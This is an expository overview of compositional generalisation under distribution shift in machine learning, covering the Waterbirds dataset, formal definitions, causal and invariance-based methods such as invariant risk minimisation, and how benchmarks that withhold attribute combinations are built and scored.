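# Compositional generalisation under distribution shift: causal and invariance-based methods and their benchmarks

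## What it means to generalise to unseen combinations

Compositional generalisation is the ability of a model to handle new combinations of parts it has already seen separately. Machine learning researchers usually treat it as a form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trains on and the data it meets later, in which only the combinations are new. They study which assumptions would guarantee correct answers on such inputs, and whether methods built on those assumptions beat ordinary training in practice.

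The usual example is Waterbirds, a small image dataset in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both. The link between bird and background is therefore a spurious correlation, an association that helps prediction in training but need not hold at test.

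Each image in the Waterbirds dataset has two attributes, bird type and background, and each pair of values is a group. The smallest of the four groups, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) removes those 56 images, so the model trains on the other three groups and first sees a waterbird on land at test time. This removes only about 1% of the data, but it changes the kind of problem, because a training method can no longer compensate for the group's rarity by giving its images extra weight.

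According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), three of the species labelled as waterbirds in the dataset are landbirds, so small differences in accuracy on it are not very reliable.

### Compositional shift, formally

Write $x$ for the input and $z=(z_1,\dots,z_m)$ for its attributes. The training distribution is $p(x,z)=p(z)\,p(x\mid z)$ and the test distribution is $q(x,z)=q(z)\,q(x\mid z)$. The support of a distribution is the set of things to which it gives non-zero probability. Let $\mathcal Z^{\text{train}}$ and $\mathcal Z^{\text{test}}$ be the groups in the support of each distribution, and let $\mathcal Z^{\times}$ be the set of all combinations that one can form from attribute values that each occur somewhere in training. Mahajan and colleagues speak of a compositional shift, a name they take from Liu,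 Alahi and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Triplet*, when two conditions hold:

1. $p(x\mid z)=q(x\mid z)$ for every $z\in\mathcal Z^{\times}$.
2. $\mathcal Z^{\text{test}}\not\subseteq\mathcal Z^{\text{train}}$, but $\mathcal Z^{\text{test}}\subseteq\mathcal Z^{\times}$.

Condition 1 requires the distribution of images given their attributes to stay the same when the frequencies of the groups change. This is an invariance. Under condition 2, some test groups never occurred in training, although each of their attribute values did. A model that is correct on all of $\mathcal Z^{\times}$ achieves Cartesian-product extrapolation. This is demanding because $m$ attributes with $d$ values each make $d^m$ groups. Ten attributes with ten values each give ten billion groups, so for data with many attributes, most combinations will be missing from any training set.

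Condition 1 can fail without the labels showing it. In ordinary photographs, a duck on land stands with its legs visible and a duck on water does not, but the label "duck" covers both. Waterbirds nearly satisfies the condition by construction, since the same cut-out birds go onto both backgrounds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tests a milder version of this problem by changing the mix of species inside the smallest Waterbirds group between training and test. Although no group is missing, most of the methods compared still lose a good deal of worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst.

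Other definitions are stricter or slightly different, so two papers can both report compositional generalisation but mean quite different degrees of it. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, require that the training and test sets share no combinations. In their example, a model trains on yellow apples and green bananas and must then recognise a green apple. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) is stricter still, requiring a classifier to get every combination right whichever valid subset of combinations it trained on. For language models that produce chains of reasoning, *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) requires the model to match the true distribution of reasoning steps on some set strictly larger than the training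 support. That larger set may exclude combinations that make no sense.

### Neighbouring problems

Several other kinds of shift look similar and call for different remedies.

| Problem | What training contains | What is new at test | With birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation shift | Every group, some of them rare | The proportions | Waterbirds on land go from rare to common |
| Compositional shift | Every attribute value, but not every group | Some combinations | The first waterbird on land |
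| Unseen attribute value | Only some values of an attribute | The value itself | The first desert background |
| Domain generalisation | Data from several sources, or domains | A whole domain | Drawings, after training on photograph collections |

Subpopulation shift is the closest relative and the one with the largest literature. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the training distribution as a mixture $\sum_g \alpha_g P_g$ and the test distribution as $\sum_g \beta_g P_g$, with the same group distributions $P_g$ in both. Since the test proportions $\beta_g$ are unknown, the usual aim is to make the worst group as good as possible:

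$$\min_f \max_g \; \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(y,f(x))\big].$$

Here $y$ is the label to predict and $\ell$ is the loss, a penalty for a wrong or badly calibrated answer. When every group occurs in training, each term inside the maximum can be estimated from at least a few examples. Under compositional shift, some group has $\alpha_g = 0$ but $\beta_g > 0$. The objective can stay the same, but there are no training examples from which to estimate that group's term.

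In domain generalisation, the test domain never occurs in training. If the domain is treated as an attribute, the test groups therefore fall outside $\mathcal Z^{\times}$. Methods for this problem typically look for something that stays the same across the training environments, which are subsets of the data that each come from one set of conditions. Mahajan and colleagues point out that the guarantees for such methods need a large diversity of environments. If the test domain did occur in training, but only with other classes of object, the problem is compositional. An unseen attribute value also lies outside $\mathcal Z^{\times}$. Camposampiero and colleagues class that case as extrapolation, and none of the models they trained handled it properly.

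Papers don't always draw these boundaries in the same place. Yang and colleagues list "attribute generalization" as one of four basic types of subpopulation shift, and describe it as the case where an attribute is totally absent from training. They include NICO++ in this category, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts whose smallest training group has zero images. Mahajan and colleagues use NICO++ as a ready-made case of compositional shift, because every context and every object occurs in training and only certain pairs are missing. The terms in a paper's title are a poor guide to the problem it studies, so it helps to check which groups had no training examples.

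*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) traces the idea of compositional generalisation to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, whose 1988 critique of neural-network theories of the mind centred on systematicity. For example, a person who understands "jump twice" and "turn" immediately understands "turn twice". Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested neural networks for this in 2018 with SCAN, a dataset of such commands, and found that networks with high training accuracy failed badly on recombined ones. COGS, a 2020 test by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, measures whether models can work out the meaning of English sentences. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, scored 96–99% on sentences like those in training and 16–35% on the held-out kinds. Since then, networks trained specifically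 for compositional skill have reached human-like systematicity, and specialised systems have reached perfect scores on such benchmarks.

"Compositional generalisation" has kept a wider meaning in that tradition. In 2020, Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues divided it into five abilities, including systematicity and productivity. Productivity is the ability to handle sentences longer or more deeply nested than any in training. Unlike the waterbird on land, a sentence with a fourth nested clause falls outside the table of known attribute values, which has no column for a fourth clause. A model may also fail on such a sentence for reasons largely unrelated to recombining parts, such as errors in tracking positions in a long sequence.

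### Why training data cannot settle the missing group

Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. From a family of models with parameters $\theta$, it picks the one with the lowest average loss on the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\theta;(x_i,y_i)\big).$$

Theory shows that, for families of functions that are not too flexible, a low training error carries over to new data if the old and new examples are independent draws from the same distribution. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) stress this condition in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, and mention a vision system that recognises cows well but fails on a cow standing on a beach.

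Under compositional shift the failure is easy to locate. If $R_z$ is a model's expected loss on group $z$, ERM aims at $\sum_z p(z)R_z$, while the test measures $\sum_z q(z)R_z$. A group with $p(z)=0$ drops out of the first sum, and a model can do arbitrarily badly on it at no cost. For a classifier that predicts the whole group from the image, the consequence is exact. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(z\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid z)\,p(z)}{\sum_{z'}p(x\mid z')\,p(z')},$$

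so a missing group gets probability zero for every image. More data of the same kind only brings the classifier closer to that zero.

Mahajan and colleagues illustrate this with four groups of points in the plane. Each attribute takes the value $-1$ or $+1$, and the points of group $(z_1,z_2)$ follow a Gaussian distribution centred at $(z_1,z_2)$ with variance one in each direction. Three groups are equally common in training, and $(-1,-1)$ is missing. For a test point at $(-1,-1)$, the centre of the missing group, the best possible classifier for the training distribution assigns a probability of 47% to each of the two neighbouring groups and 6% to the far one. It therefore puts the probability that $z_1=-1$ at only 47% and gets that attribute wrong, and by symmetry it gets $z_2$ wrong too. If all four groups are equally common at test time, the correct probability at this point is 78% for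 the missing group and 88% for $z_1=-1$.

The clouds overlap, so training fixes some answer at that point. Images overlap much less, and there the training data leave the answer open. In Waterbirds without its fourth group, one possible rule labels each image by the bird. Another labels every image with a land background "landbird" and uses the bird only when the background is water. Both rules are right on every training image, but they disagree on every waterbird on land. Even more rules fit the training data in the example of yellow apples and green bananas, where a classifier could infer the fruit from the colour and the colour from the shape without making any training errors. Which rule a neural network ends up near depends on its inductive bias, the preferences built into its architecture and training procedure.

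*Stable but Hidden* (Sevi and Laulainen, 2026) gives a short argument that data on separate factors cannot alone determine the effect of combining them. Suppose chemists have measured materials that contain element A and materials that contain element B, but none that contain both. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the amounts of each element. In every measured material at least one amount is zero, so $x_Ax_B$ is zero. If a function $g(x)$ fits the measurements, then $g(x)+\lambda x_Ax_B$ fits them equally well for any nonzero $\lambda$, but the two functions differ on every material that contains both elements. The same argument applies to predicting double mutants from single mutants and drug combinations from single drugs.

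They also calculate the unavoidable error. Even a learner that knows $g$ and the size of $\lambda$ exactly cannot determine the sign of $\lambda$, because the measurements are the same under either sign. The prediction that minimises the worst-case error is the midpoint, $g$, which has an expected squared error of $\lambda^2\,\mathbb E[(x_Ax_B)^2]$ over the unmeasured materials. This error does not depend on the number of measurements.

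Agreement among several models does not show that their predictions are right, because models with the same inductive bias can all leave out the product term and be wrong by the same amount. In Sevi and Laulainen's experiments on materials data, some element pairs were consistently harder than others across different learners, yet disagreement within an ensemble was a poor predictor of which pairs those were. Pretraining on other data did not remove the gap either. With a fixed pretrained representation, withholding the labels of materials that contained both elements worsened the ranking of materials by stability for 90% of 30 element pairs, and by more than withholding comparable amounts of other data. Joint measurements help, but a model that faces a new combination with no examples has none. If the missing interaction has $r$ unknown coefficients in a known form, the error after $m$ well-chosen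 joint measurements shrinks in proportion to $r/m$.

The same obstacle appears when the parts are objects. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, prove that for any set of training layouts, any new layout and any account of how the scenes arise, a rival account exists that agrees on all the training layouts and disagrees on the new one. In their traffic example, a car normally brakes when a signal that controls it shows "walk" to pedestrians. Every car in the training scene has at most one such signal, so a mechanism that combines signals by "or" (brake if any shows "walk") produces the same data as one that combines them by "exclusive or" (brake if an odd number do). If a car has two signals, both at "walk", and nobody is crossing, it brakes with probability 0.8 under the first mechanism and 0.2 under the second. The theorem concerns complete distributions,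 so even unlimited data from the training layouts would not distinguish the rival accounts.

Every guarantee for unseen combinations therefore rests on an assumption about how the attributes combine. Setting $\lambda=0$, for example, means assuming that the elements do not interact. If a method without a stated assumption scores well on a benchmark, its inductive bias happened to suit that dataset, and the training data could not have confirmed this beforehand.

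### The causal background

Many of the assumptions on offer use the language of causality. Its basic object is the structural causal model, which assigns each variable a value computed from its direct causes and a noise term of its own:

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i),$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ (for "parents") are the direct causes and $U_i$ is the noise. An arrow from each cause to each effect gives the causal graph. The function $f_i$ together with its noise is the causal mechanism for $X_i$, and one can equally describe it by the conditional distribution $p(X_i\mid \mathrm{PA}_i)$. An intervention replaces one of these assignments, for instance with a constant, and leaves the others as they were.

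Interventions can distinguish between causal structures that produce the same correlations. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe two genes whose activity is equally correlated with a trait. Gene A causes the trait, while gene B is correlated with it only because the two share a common cause, or confounder. Both genes are useful predictors as long as nobody intervenes, but switching off gene A changes the trait and switching off gene B does not. In photographs of wild birds, the confounder is the photographer's location, which influences both which birds appear and the background.

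The principle of independent causal mechanisms holds that changing one mechanism in a system does not change the others, and that knowing one gives no information about the others. The standard illustration uses weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude $A$, but the physics that makes high places cold is the same, so $p(T\mid A)$, the distribution of temperature given altitude, should carry over between them. The reverse conditional, $p(A\mid T)$, depends on both the physics and the local geography, so it does not carry over.

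The direction in which a model predicts therefore matters. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) call prediction causal when it goes from cause to effect and anticausal when it goes from effect to cause. Reading handwritten digits is anticausal because the writer's intention to write a particular digit $y$ produces the image $x$. The stable part is then $p(x\mid y)$, which describes how a given digit turns into an image. If some digits become more common, $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same, but $p(y\mid x)$, which a classifier learns, changes. The new $p(y\mid x)$ can be calculated with Bayes' rule from the old $p(x\mid y)$ and the new digit frequencies. In causal prediction, $p(y\mid x)$ should stay fixed when the distribution of inputs changes, although a model fitted to limited data may still predict poorly where it had few inputs.

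Waterbirds is anticausal in this sense, since the bird and background produce the image. Condition 1 of compositional shift is the principle of independent mechanisms applied to $p(x\mid z)$, and the shift is an extreme change in the frequencies $p(z)$, where some start at zero. *Causal Triplet* applies a similar argument to recognising an action from images taken before and after it. Opening a door should have the same effect on the door even when unobserved confounders change which actions occur in which surroundings.

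Even if $p(x\mid z)$ is the same in training and test, a model cannot learn it for a $z$ that never occurred unless something connects that $z$ to cases in the data. For example, if temperature depends on altitude and latitude, and no station is both high and far north, the physics in such places may be stable but still unknown. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) supplies the connection by breaking the process that generates an image into smaller mechanisms, each with only a few inputs. A model can handle a new combination if, for every mechanism, the inputs it needs have already occurred in some training example. It can then handle "peacock eating rice" if it has learned the eating part from, say, "chicken eating rice". The fewer inputs each mechanism has, the more new combinations the model can handle. Waterbirds fits this pattern unusually well because the pasting procedure makes the bird's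 pixels depend on the bird and the surrounding pixels depend on the background. A photograph of a real duck walking through a forest, with its legs showing and leaves in front of it, fits less well.

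## How tests of unseen combinations are built

A benchmark for compositional generalisation consists of a dataset with labelled attributes and a rule that decides which combinations to withhold from training. The rule can matter as much as the data. *KamonBench* (Sproat and Peluchetti, 2026) trained one image-recognition architecture on synthetic Japanese family crests under three rules. The architecture described 77% of the test crests correctly under one rule and 59% under another, although the crests came from the same collection and every element in them had occurred in training.

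### Ways of withholding combinations

The simplest way to test unseen combinations is to remove one group from the training data, such as the images of waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. Researchers do the same with CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces.

Datasets with more than two attributes allow more choices about what to withhold from training. Some studies remove only the images whose values all fall in a chosen range. Others pick two attributes and withhold certain pairs of values, whatever the remaining attributes are. Withholding "small, blue and cube" leaves small cubes of other colours in the training set, whereas withholding "small and cube" removes all small cubes.

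*Decomposed Vision-Language Alignment for Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (2026), which concerns finding and outlining buildings in images, uses an extreme rule. Training keeps only four pairs of roof type and building use: hipped and residential, gable and commercial, flat and industrial, and "other" and public. Each roof type occurs with exactly one use, so a model can infer one from the other, as with the yellow apples and green bananas. The paper measures how much worse a model does on unseen pairs as a relative drop, which is one minus the ratio of precision on unseen pairs to precision on seen pairs. The two precisions should be reported with the drop, because a model that is equally bad on both kinds of pair has a drop of zero.

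For tasks made of steps, the parts are operations, and the rule for splitting the data withholds some sequences of them from training. A model might train on "shift each letter, then sort" and be tested on "sort, then shift each letter".

### The similarity index

Camposampiero and colleagues put most of these rules on one scale. Take a test combination $z$ with $m$ attributes, find the training combination most similar to it, and count the values they share. Their compositional similarity index $c$ is the minimum for this count:

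$$c\;\le\;\max_{z'\in\mathcal Z^{\text{train}}}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1[z_i=z'_i]\;\le\;m-1\qquad\text{for every } z\in\mathcal Z^{\text{test}}.$$

At $c=m$ every test combination occurred in training, and at $c=0$ some test images consist entirely of unseen values. Compositional generalisation covers the levels from 1 to $m-1$. Earlier studies used levels at opposite ends of this range, often without reporting this, so their scores are hard to compare. Waterbirds has only two attributes, so its only compositional level is $c=1$.

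To build a split at a given level, Camposampiero and colleagues use a procedure they call orthotopic evaluation, after the orthotope, a box in any number of dimensions:

1. For each attribute, reserve some of its values.
2. List every subset of $c+1$ attributes.
3. For each subset, remove from training all images that have reserved values on every attribute in it.
4. Use the removed images as the test set.

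An image stays in the training set if at most $c$ of its values are reserved. Shapes3D, for example, is a collection of computer-drawn solids in a coloured room. Three of its attributes are size (eight values), shape (four) and object colour (ten), which form 320 combinations. Suppose the reserved values are the two smallest sizes, the cube and three shades of blue.

| $c$ | What training lacks | Combinations withheld | Fewest values shared with training |
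|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Small blue cubes | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | Small cubes, blue cubes and small blue objects | 56 | 1 |
| 0 | Everything small, everything blue and all cubes | 194 | 0 |

At $c=2$, a network can recognise a small blue cube even if it has learned a single internal code for "small cube" instead of separate codes for size and shape. It has seen small cubes of other colours in training, so only the combination with blue is new. At $c=1$ it has never seen a small cube, so a joint code does not help. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore call the ability tested at $c=1$ disentangled compositional generalisation, and the ability tested at higher levels entangled compositional generalisation.

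Orthotopic evaluation also needs only one training run, because it removes all the boxes at once. Testing pairs of attributes one at a time takes a separate run for each pair, or ten runs for five attributes.

### What standard networks score

Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models, most of them for a comparison with pair-wise splits. The models covered the main families of image classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and plain multilayer networks. The six datasets were Shapes3D, dSprites (flat white shapes), I-RAVEN (panels from visual puzzles), CLEVR (rendered solids in different materials), Cars3D (rendered cars) and MPI3D (photographs of objects held by a robot arm). At every level of $c$, the models were trained on about 60% of each dataset. A prediction counted as correct only if every attribute was right.

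The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. The "seen" column gives its accuracy on new images of combinations that appeared in training, from the runs at $c=1$.

| Dataset | Seen | $c=0$ | $c=1$ | $c=2$ | $c=3$ | $c=4$ | $c=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 100 | 0 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| MPI3D | 99 | 0 | 42 | 56 | 95 | 66 | 96 |
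| Cars3D | 93 | 0 | 34 | 51 | – | – | – |
| CLEVR | 100 | 0 | 25 | 45 | 72 | – | – |
| dSprites | 100 | 0 | 21 | 87 | 98 | – | – |
| I-RAVEN | 100 | 0 | 11 | 18 | – | – | – |

Nearly all the networks were close to perfect on seen combinations, but all of them failed at $c=0$. The test makes this failure almost inevitable, because a classifier never receives an example with the unseen label, so training only pushes the output for that label down. A single wrong attribute also makes the whole prediction wrong.

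Between these extremes, the same network's accuracy on the same dataset can vary widely. On dSprites, ResNet-18 gets 98% at $c=3$ and 21% at $c=1$. Camposampiero and colleagues attribute the whole effect to the similarity between training and test combinations, since the amount of training data stays about the same, but that is probably too strong. On MPI3D, accuracy falls from 95% at $c=3$ to 66% at $c=4$ and then recovers to 96%, and nearly all the other networks show the same dip. Similarity was also not the only thing that changed, because the researchers had to reserve more values as $c$ rose to keep the training share near 60% (in Shapes3D, three of the ten floor colours at $c=1$ and eight of the ten at $c=4$).

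The levels kept the same order in a noisier test. Camposampiero and colleagues corrupted labels in 10% of the MPI3D training images and removed all labels for two attributes. A larger network, ResNet-50, then scored 0%, 38%, 58% and 75% for $c$ = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Training for up to 240 times as many steps on three of the datasets did not close the gap on withheld pairs. The networks either converged to an imperfect solution or got worse.

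Accuracy under orthotopic evaluation was 11.6% lower on average than under pair-wise splits. This gap reflects several differences between the evaluations. The orthotopic splits withheld 40% of the data, compared with 10% for the pair-wise splits, and the orthotopic models had to predict all the attributes of interest rather than two. If a model got each attribute right 90% of the time, independently, it would get two attributes right 81% of the time and five right only 59% of the time. The families of networks ranked in much the same order under both kinds of split, with plain multilayer networks last and networks that process each attribute separately first.

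Pair-wise splits still help locate failures. Shape and size were hard to recombine in every dataset that had both. When Camposampiero and colleagues withheld pairs of shape and size in dSprites, most standard networks scored 100% on seen pairs and 0% on the new ones. ResNet-18's orthotopic score on the same dataset is 21%. That score averages over images with different withheld pairs, including pairs that involve an object's position, so it doesn't show that the network failed completely on shape and size.

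Orthotopic evaluation puts the withheld box in a corner, so the withheld values of an ordered attribute such as size are at one end of the scale. If the box were in the middle, a network could succeed by interpolating between neighbouring sizes, without learning to treat the attributes separately.

### New sequences that compute old functions

Counting shared parts can miss the most important similarity between sequences of operations, because two sequences may look different and still do the same thing. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) call this composition equivalence in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. Sequences $F$ and $F'$ are equivalent on a set of inputs $S$ if $F(x)=F'(x)$ for every $x$ in $S$. For example, picking the most frequent letter of a string and then sorting the result is equivalent to sorting first and then picking the most frequent letter.

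One study trained small transformers to apply a list of operations to a string. "Direct" models learned to output only the final string, while "step-by-step" models also learned to output the string after each operation. One set of tasks used six random one-to-one letter substitutions. Different sequences of these almost never compute the same function, and a check on 1,000 random strings found no duplicates. The other set used six ordinary string operations, such as sorting, joining two strings and keeping only the vowels, and different sequences of these are often equivalent.

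The direct models scored exactly 0% on unseen sequences of substitutions at every length from two to six. The researchers then added an identity operation, which returns the string unchanged, and the same architecture became nearly perfect. Six substitutions and one identity can be ordered in 5,040 ways, but these produce only 720 different functions, because the position of the identity doesn't affect the result. Each function therefore has seven equivalent orderings, and a random 80/20 split almost always puts some of them in the training set. The models needed to see four or five orderings of a function before they could handle the others. They had learned which orderings were equivalent, so they didn't need to work out the result of a new combination.

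With the string operations, Pruthi and colleagues varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in the training data. Accuracy was 0.4% when no test sequence had an equivalent, 10% when half did, and 78% when all did. Making the network four times as deep did not change the general pattern on either set of tasks.

Removing exact duplicates from a benchmark is not enough to prevent this. In the main experiments, Pruthi and colleagues linked two sequences if they gave the same output on at least 1% of random strings, and put all linked sequences in one class. Direct models trained and tested on separate classes scored 4%. When the researchers raised the threshold to 95%, the models scored 84% on a split with supposedly no overlap, because many weaker equivalences remained.

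The 1% rule builds classes through chains of links, so two members of a class need not agree on anything. The 720 orderings of the six string operations fell into only 14 classes. The two classes the paper shows differ mainly in their final operations, so keeping classes apart may also keep certain endings out of training. The substitution tasks are better evidence because their equivalences are exact. Accuracy on those tasks also rose with the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training.

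Missing endings are an example of the other property that Pruthi and colleagues examine, module coverage. This is the extent to which each operation appears in the same positions, and next to the same neighbours, in training and test. For sequences of $k$ operations, with $T_j$ the operation in position $j$, they measure the shift in positions as

$$D_{\text{pos}}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{test}}(T_j)\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(T_j)\big),$$

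where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. A similar formula covers pairs of neighbouring operations. If "the operation in position $j$" is treated as an attribute, an operation that never came first in training is an unseen attribute value when it comes first at test. A split that looks compositional can thus include a harder problem.

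Accuracy fell steadily as $D_{\text{pos}}$ grew, for both direct and step-by-step models. Skewing the positions also reduced the number of different training sequences, from 360 to 50 at the extreme, so Pruthi and colleagues compared the results with those from unskewed training sets of the same size. Coverage still had an effect, although for string operations it was smaller than before. Coverage also helps explain why step-by-step models did well on new sequences of the length they had trained on but much worse on other lengths. The researchers padded shorter sequences with identity operations, which changed how often each operation appeared in each position.

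Pruthi and colleagues argue from these results that many reported successes of direct models may be artefacts of the split. Most studies divide sequences at random and count a sequence as unseen if it was not in training. If the operations allow different sequences to compute the same function, a random split leaves such equivalents in both the training and test sets, and padding with identities creates more. Pruthi and colleagues consider this a likely reason why Ramesh and colleagues found limited but non-zero success with letter substitutions in 2024, while the new experiments gave zero. The earlier study used identity padding and apparently scored training and test sequences together. Pruthi and colleagues propose counting a sequence as unseen only if no training sequence computes the same function.

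The claim is persuasive for direct models, but it does not extend to all transformers. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect on new sequences of substitutions, where equivalence could not have helped them. The evidence from string operations was less clear, because these models sometimes reached the right final answer through wrong intermediate results.

Evidence from larger models is more limited. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama3-8B to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with several solutions to each problem. Accuracy on nine selected problems rose substantially when the training data included other solutions to the same problems, and barely rose otherwise. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern. But real solutions vary in length, structure and the libraries they use, and the researchers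 do not claim that equivalence between solutions explains the whole gain.

### Tests generated from a grammar

Experimenters who generate a dataset from explicit rules know the attribute values exactly, can produce or withhold any combination, and can trace a wrong answer to the part that caused it.

*COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to pictures on a small grid. Its generator has 28 operations on objects, such as rotating, cropping and recolouring, and a model must draw the grid that results from a given sequence of them. The generator excludes any operation that a sequence of others could always reproduce, such as "move up and right", which "move up" and "move right" already cover. This limits composition equivalence but does not eliminate it, since moving up and then right still gives the same picture as moving right and then up.

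Small transformers trained from scratch on single operations and some pairs scored up to 81% on the pairs they had trained on and at most 0.1% on new pairs. Equivalent sequences evidently helped them little. The models often applied an operation familiar from training even when the instructions named another. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues also gave five worked examples to several then-current large language models. The best of them, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 39 of 50 problems whose pair of operations appeared in the examples and 14 of 50 with a new pair. With such a model, researchers can control only which combinations are left out of the prompt, because nobody outside the company knows which ones were in its training data.

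KamonBench, the collection of family crests, is closer to ordinary image recognition. Each crest has a central motif such as a crab, a modifier such as "three stacked", and usually a container such as a circle around it. Sproat and Peluchetti compared an ordinary random split with three rules that withhold combinations. These are the percentages of fully correct descriptions for a convolutional network that reads a crest from the outside in:

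| What the split withholds | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (random split) | 82 |
| Whole combinations of container, modifier and motif | 77 |
| Pairs of container and motif | 71 |
| Pairs of modifier and motif | 59 |

Withholding whole combinations made little difference because most crests in the random test set already had combinations absent from the training set. The 20,000 crests cover a small part of about 770,000 possible combinations, and 1,698 of the 2,000 crests in the random test set had unseen combinations. Only 607 had a new pair of modifier and motif. A random split of sparse data can therefore be a compositional test even if nobody planned it, and counting the missing combinations is the only way to tell how hard the test is.

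Separate scores for each attribute help to explain the errors. On the random split, the network identified containers and modifiers about 99% of the time and motifs 83% of the time. There are 3,513 motifs and 16,000 training crests, so a typical motif appears in fewer than five crests, in addition to pictures of it on its own. Much of the difficulty may be in recognising a rarely seen motif once a modifier has shrunk or rearranged it. A reader who saw only the total score might have concluded that the network was generally unable to recombine parts. The synthetic crests allow this control but are less realistic, and models trained on them did poorly on 114 real crests.

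### Choosing a model without seeing the answers

Even when a split is careful, choosing between models can leak information about the withheld combinations. Training produces many candidate models, from different settings and different points in the same run, and researchers usually keep the one that does best on a separate validation set. If that set contains the withheld combinations, they influence which model is kept. In Waterbirds, for example, someone might remove waterbirds on land from the training images but leave them in the validation images. の model with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation images would then be selected partly for its performance on the "unseen" group.

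Camposampiero and colleagues measured how much selecting a model on the withheld combinations can raise its test accuracy. In their pair-wise experiments, they compared the model chosen for its accuracy on seen combinations with the model that had the highest test accuracy at any point in the same run. The gap averaged 9.3 percentage points. A method tuned on the withheld combinations could therefore appear much better than an equally good method tuned without them.

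A legitimate alternative is to withhold additional combinations from training and validate only on those. Camposampiero and colleagues tried this with one extra combination, and the gap was slightly larger, at 10.0 points. Accuracy on a single combination can predict accuracy on the rest poorly. In the $c=1$ experiment on dSprites, ResNet-18 scored 100% on the extra combination and 21% on the test set. Validating on several extra combinations might work better, but a small dataset may have none to spare. If waterbirds on land are already withheld from Waterbirds, also removing landbirds on water would leave bird and background perfectly correlated in training. Removing waterbirds on water instead would leave no waterbirds, and removing landbirds on land would leave no land backgrounds.

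## Learning predictors that stay optimal across environments

A common approach to spurious correlations is to train on several environments and look for one predictor that is optimal in all of them. An association such as "water means waterbird" usually varies in strength between environments, so a predictor that relies on it should not be optimal everywhere. Researchers developed this approach mainly for domain generalisation. It does not carry over directly to compositional shift, because a combination missing from the training data can make the wrong predictor optimal.

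### From causal variables to learned features

The approach grew out of invariant causal prediction, a statistical method that Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015). A model that predicts a variable from its direct causes should keep working when someone intervenes on other variables, whereas a model that uses other correlations may fail badly. To find the causes, the method therefore fits regressions on different subsets of the input variables and keeps the subsets whose errors follow the same distribution in every environment. With high probability, the set of true direct causes is one of the subsets it keeps, so the method can also give confidence intervals for the causal effects.

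Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use a small example to show what the method can and cannot do. A cause $X_1$ produces $Y$, and $Y$ produces an effect $X_2$:

$$X_1\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y=X_1+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2=Y+\mathcal N(0,1).$$

There are two training environments, with $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. The task is to predict $Y$, and the best regression coefficients depend on which inputs the model uses:

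| Inputs | Coefficients at $\sigma^2=10$ | Coefficients at $\sigma^2=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on the cause stays the same across environments. Standard training on the pooled data puts nearly all the weight on the effect, $X_2$, because the effect carries less noise than the cause. The resulting model's predictions become useless if someone sets $X_2$ to a million.

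Invariant causal prediction fails here too, rejecting even the correct subset because the errors of the regression on $X_1$ have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The method also needs input variables that could plausibly be causes, and a single pixel does not cause an image's label. The number of subsets to check grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, replaces the search over subsets with a learned representation $\Phi$ of the input and a classifier $w$ on top of it. With $R^e$ for the expected loss, or risk, in environment $e$, the objective is

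$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The optimisation problem has two levels, because checking the constraint requires solving another minimisation in each environment. For squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint means that the average label given $\Phi(x)=h$ must be the same in all environments, for every value $h$ that occurs in all of them. It does not restrict the average label for values that occur in only one environment.

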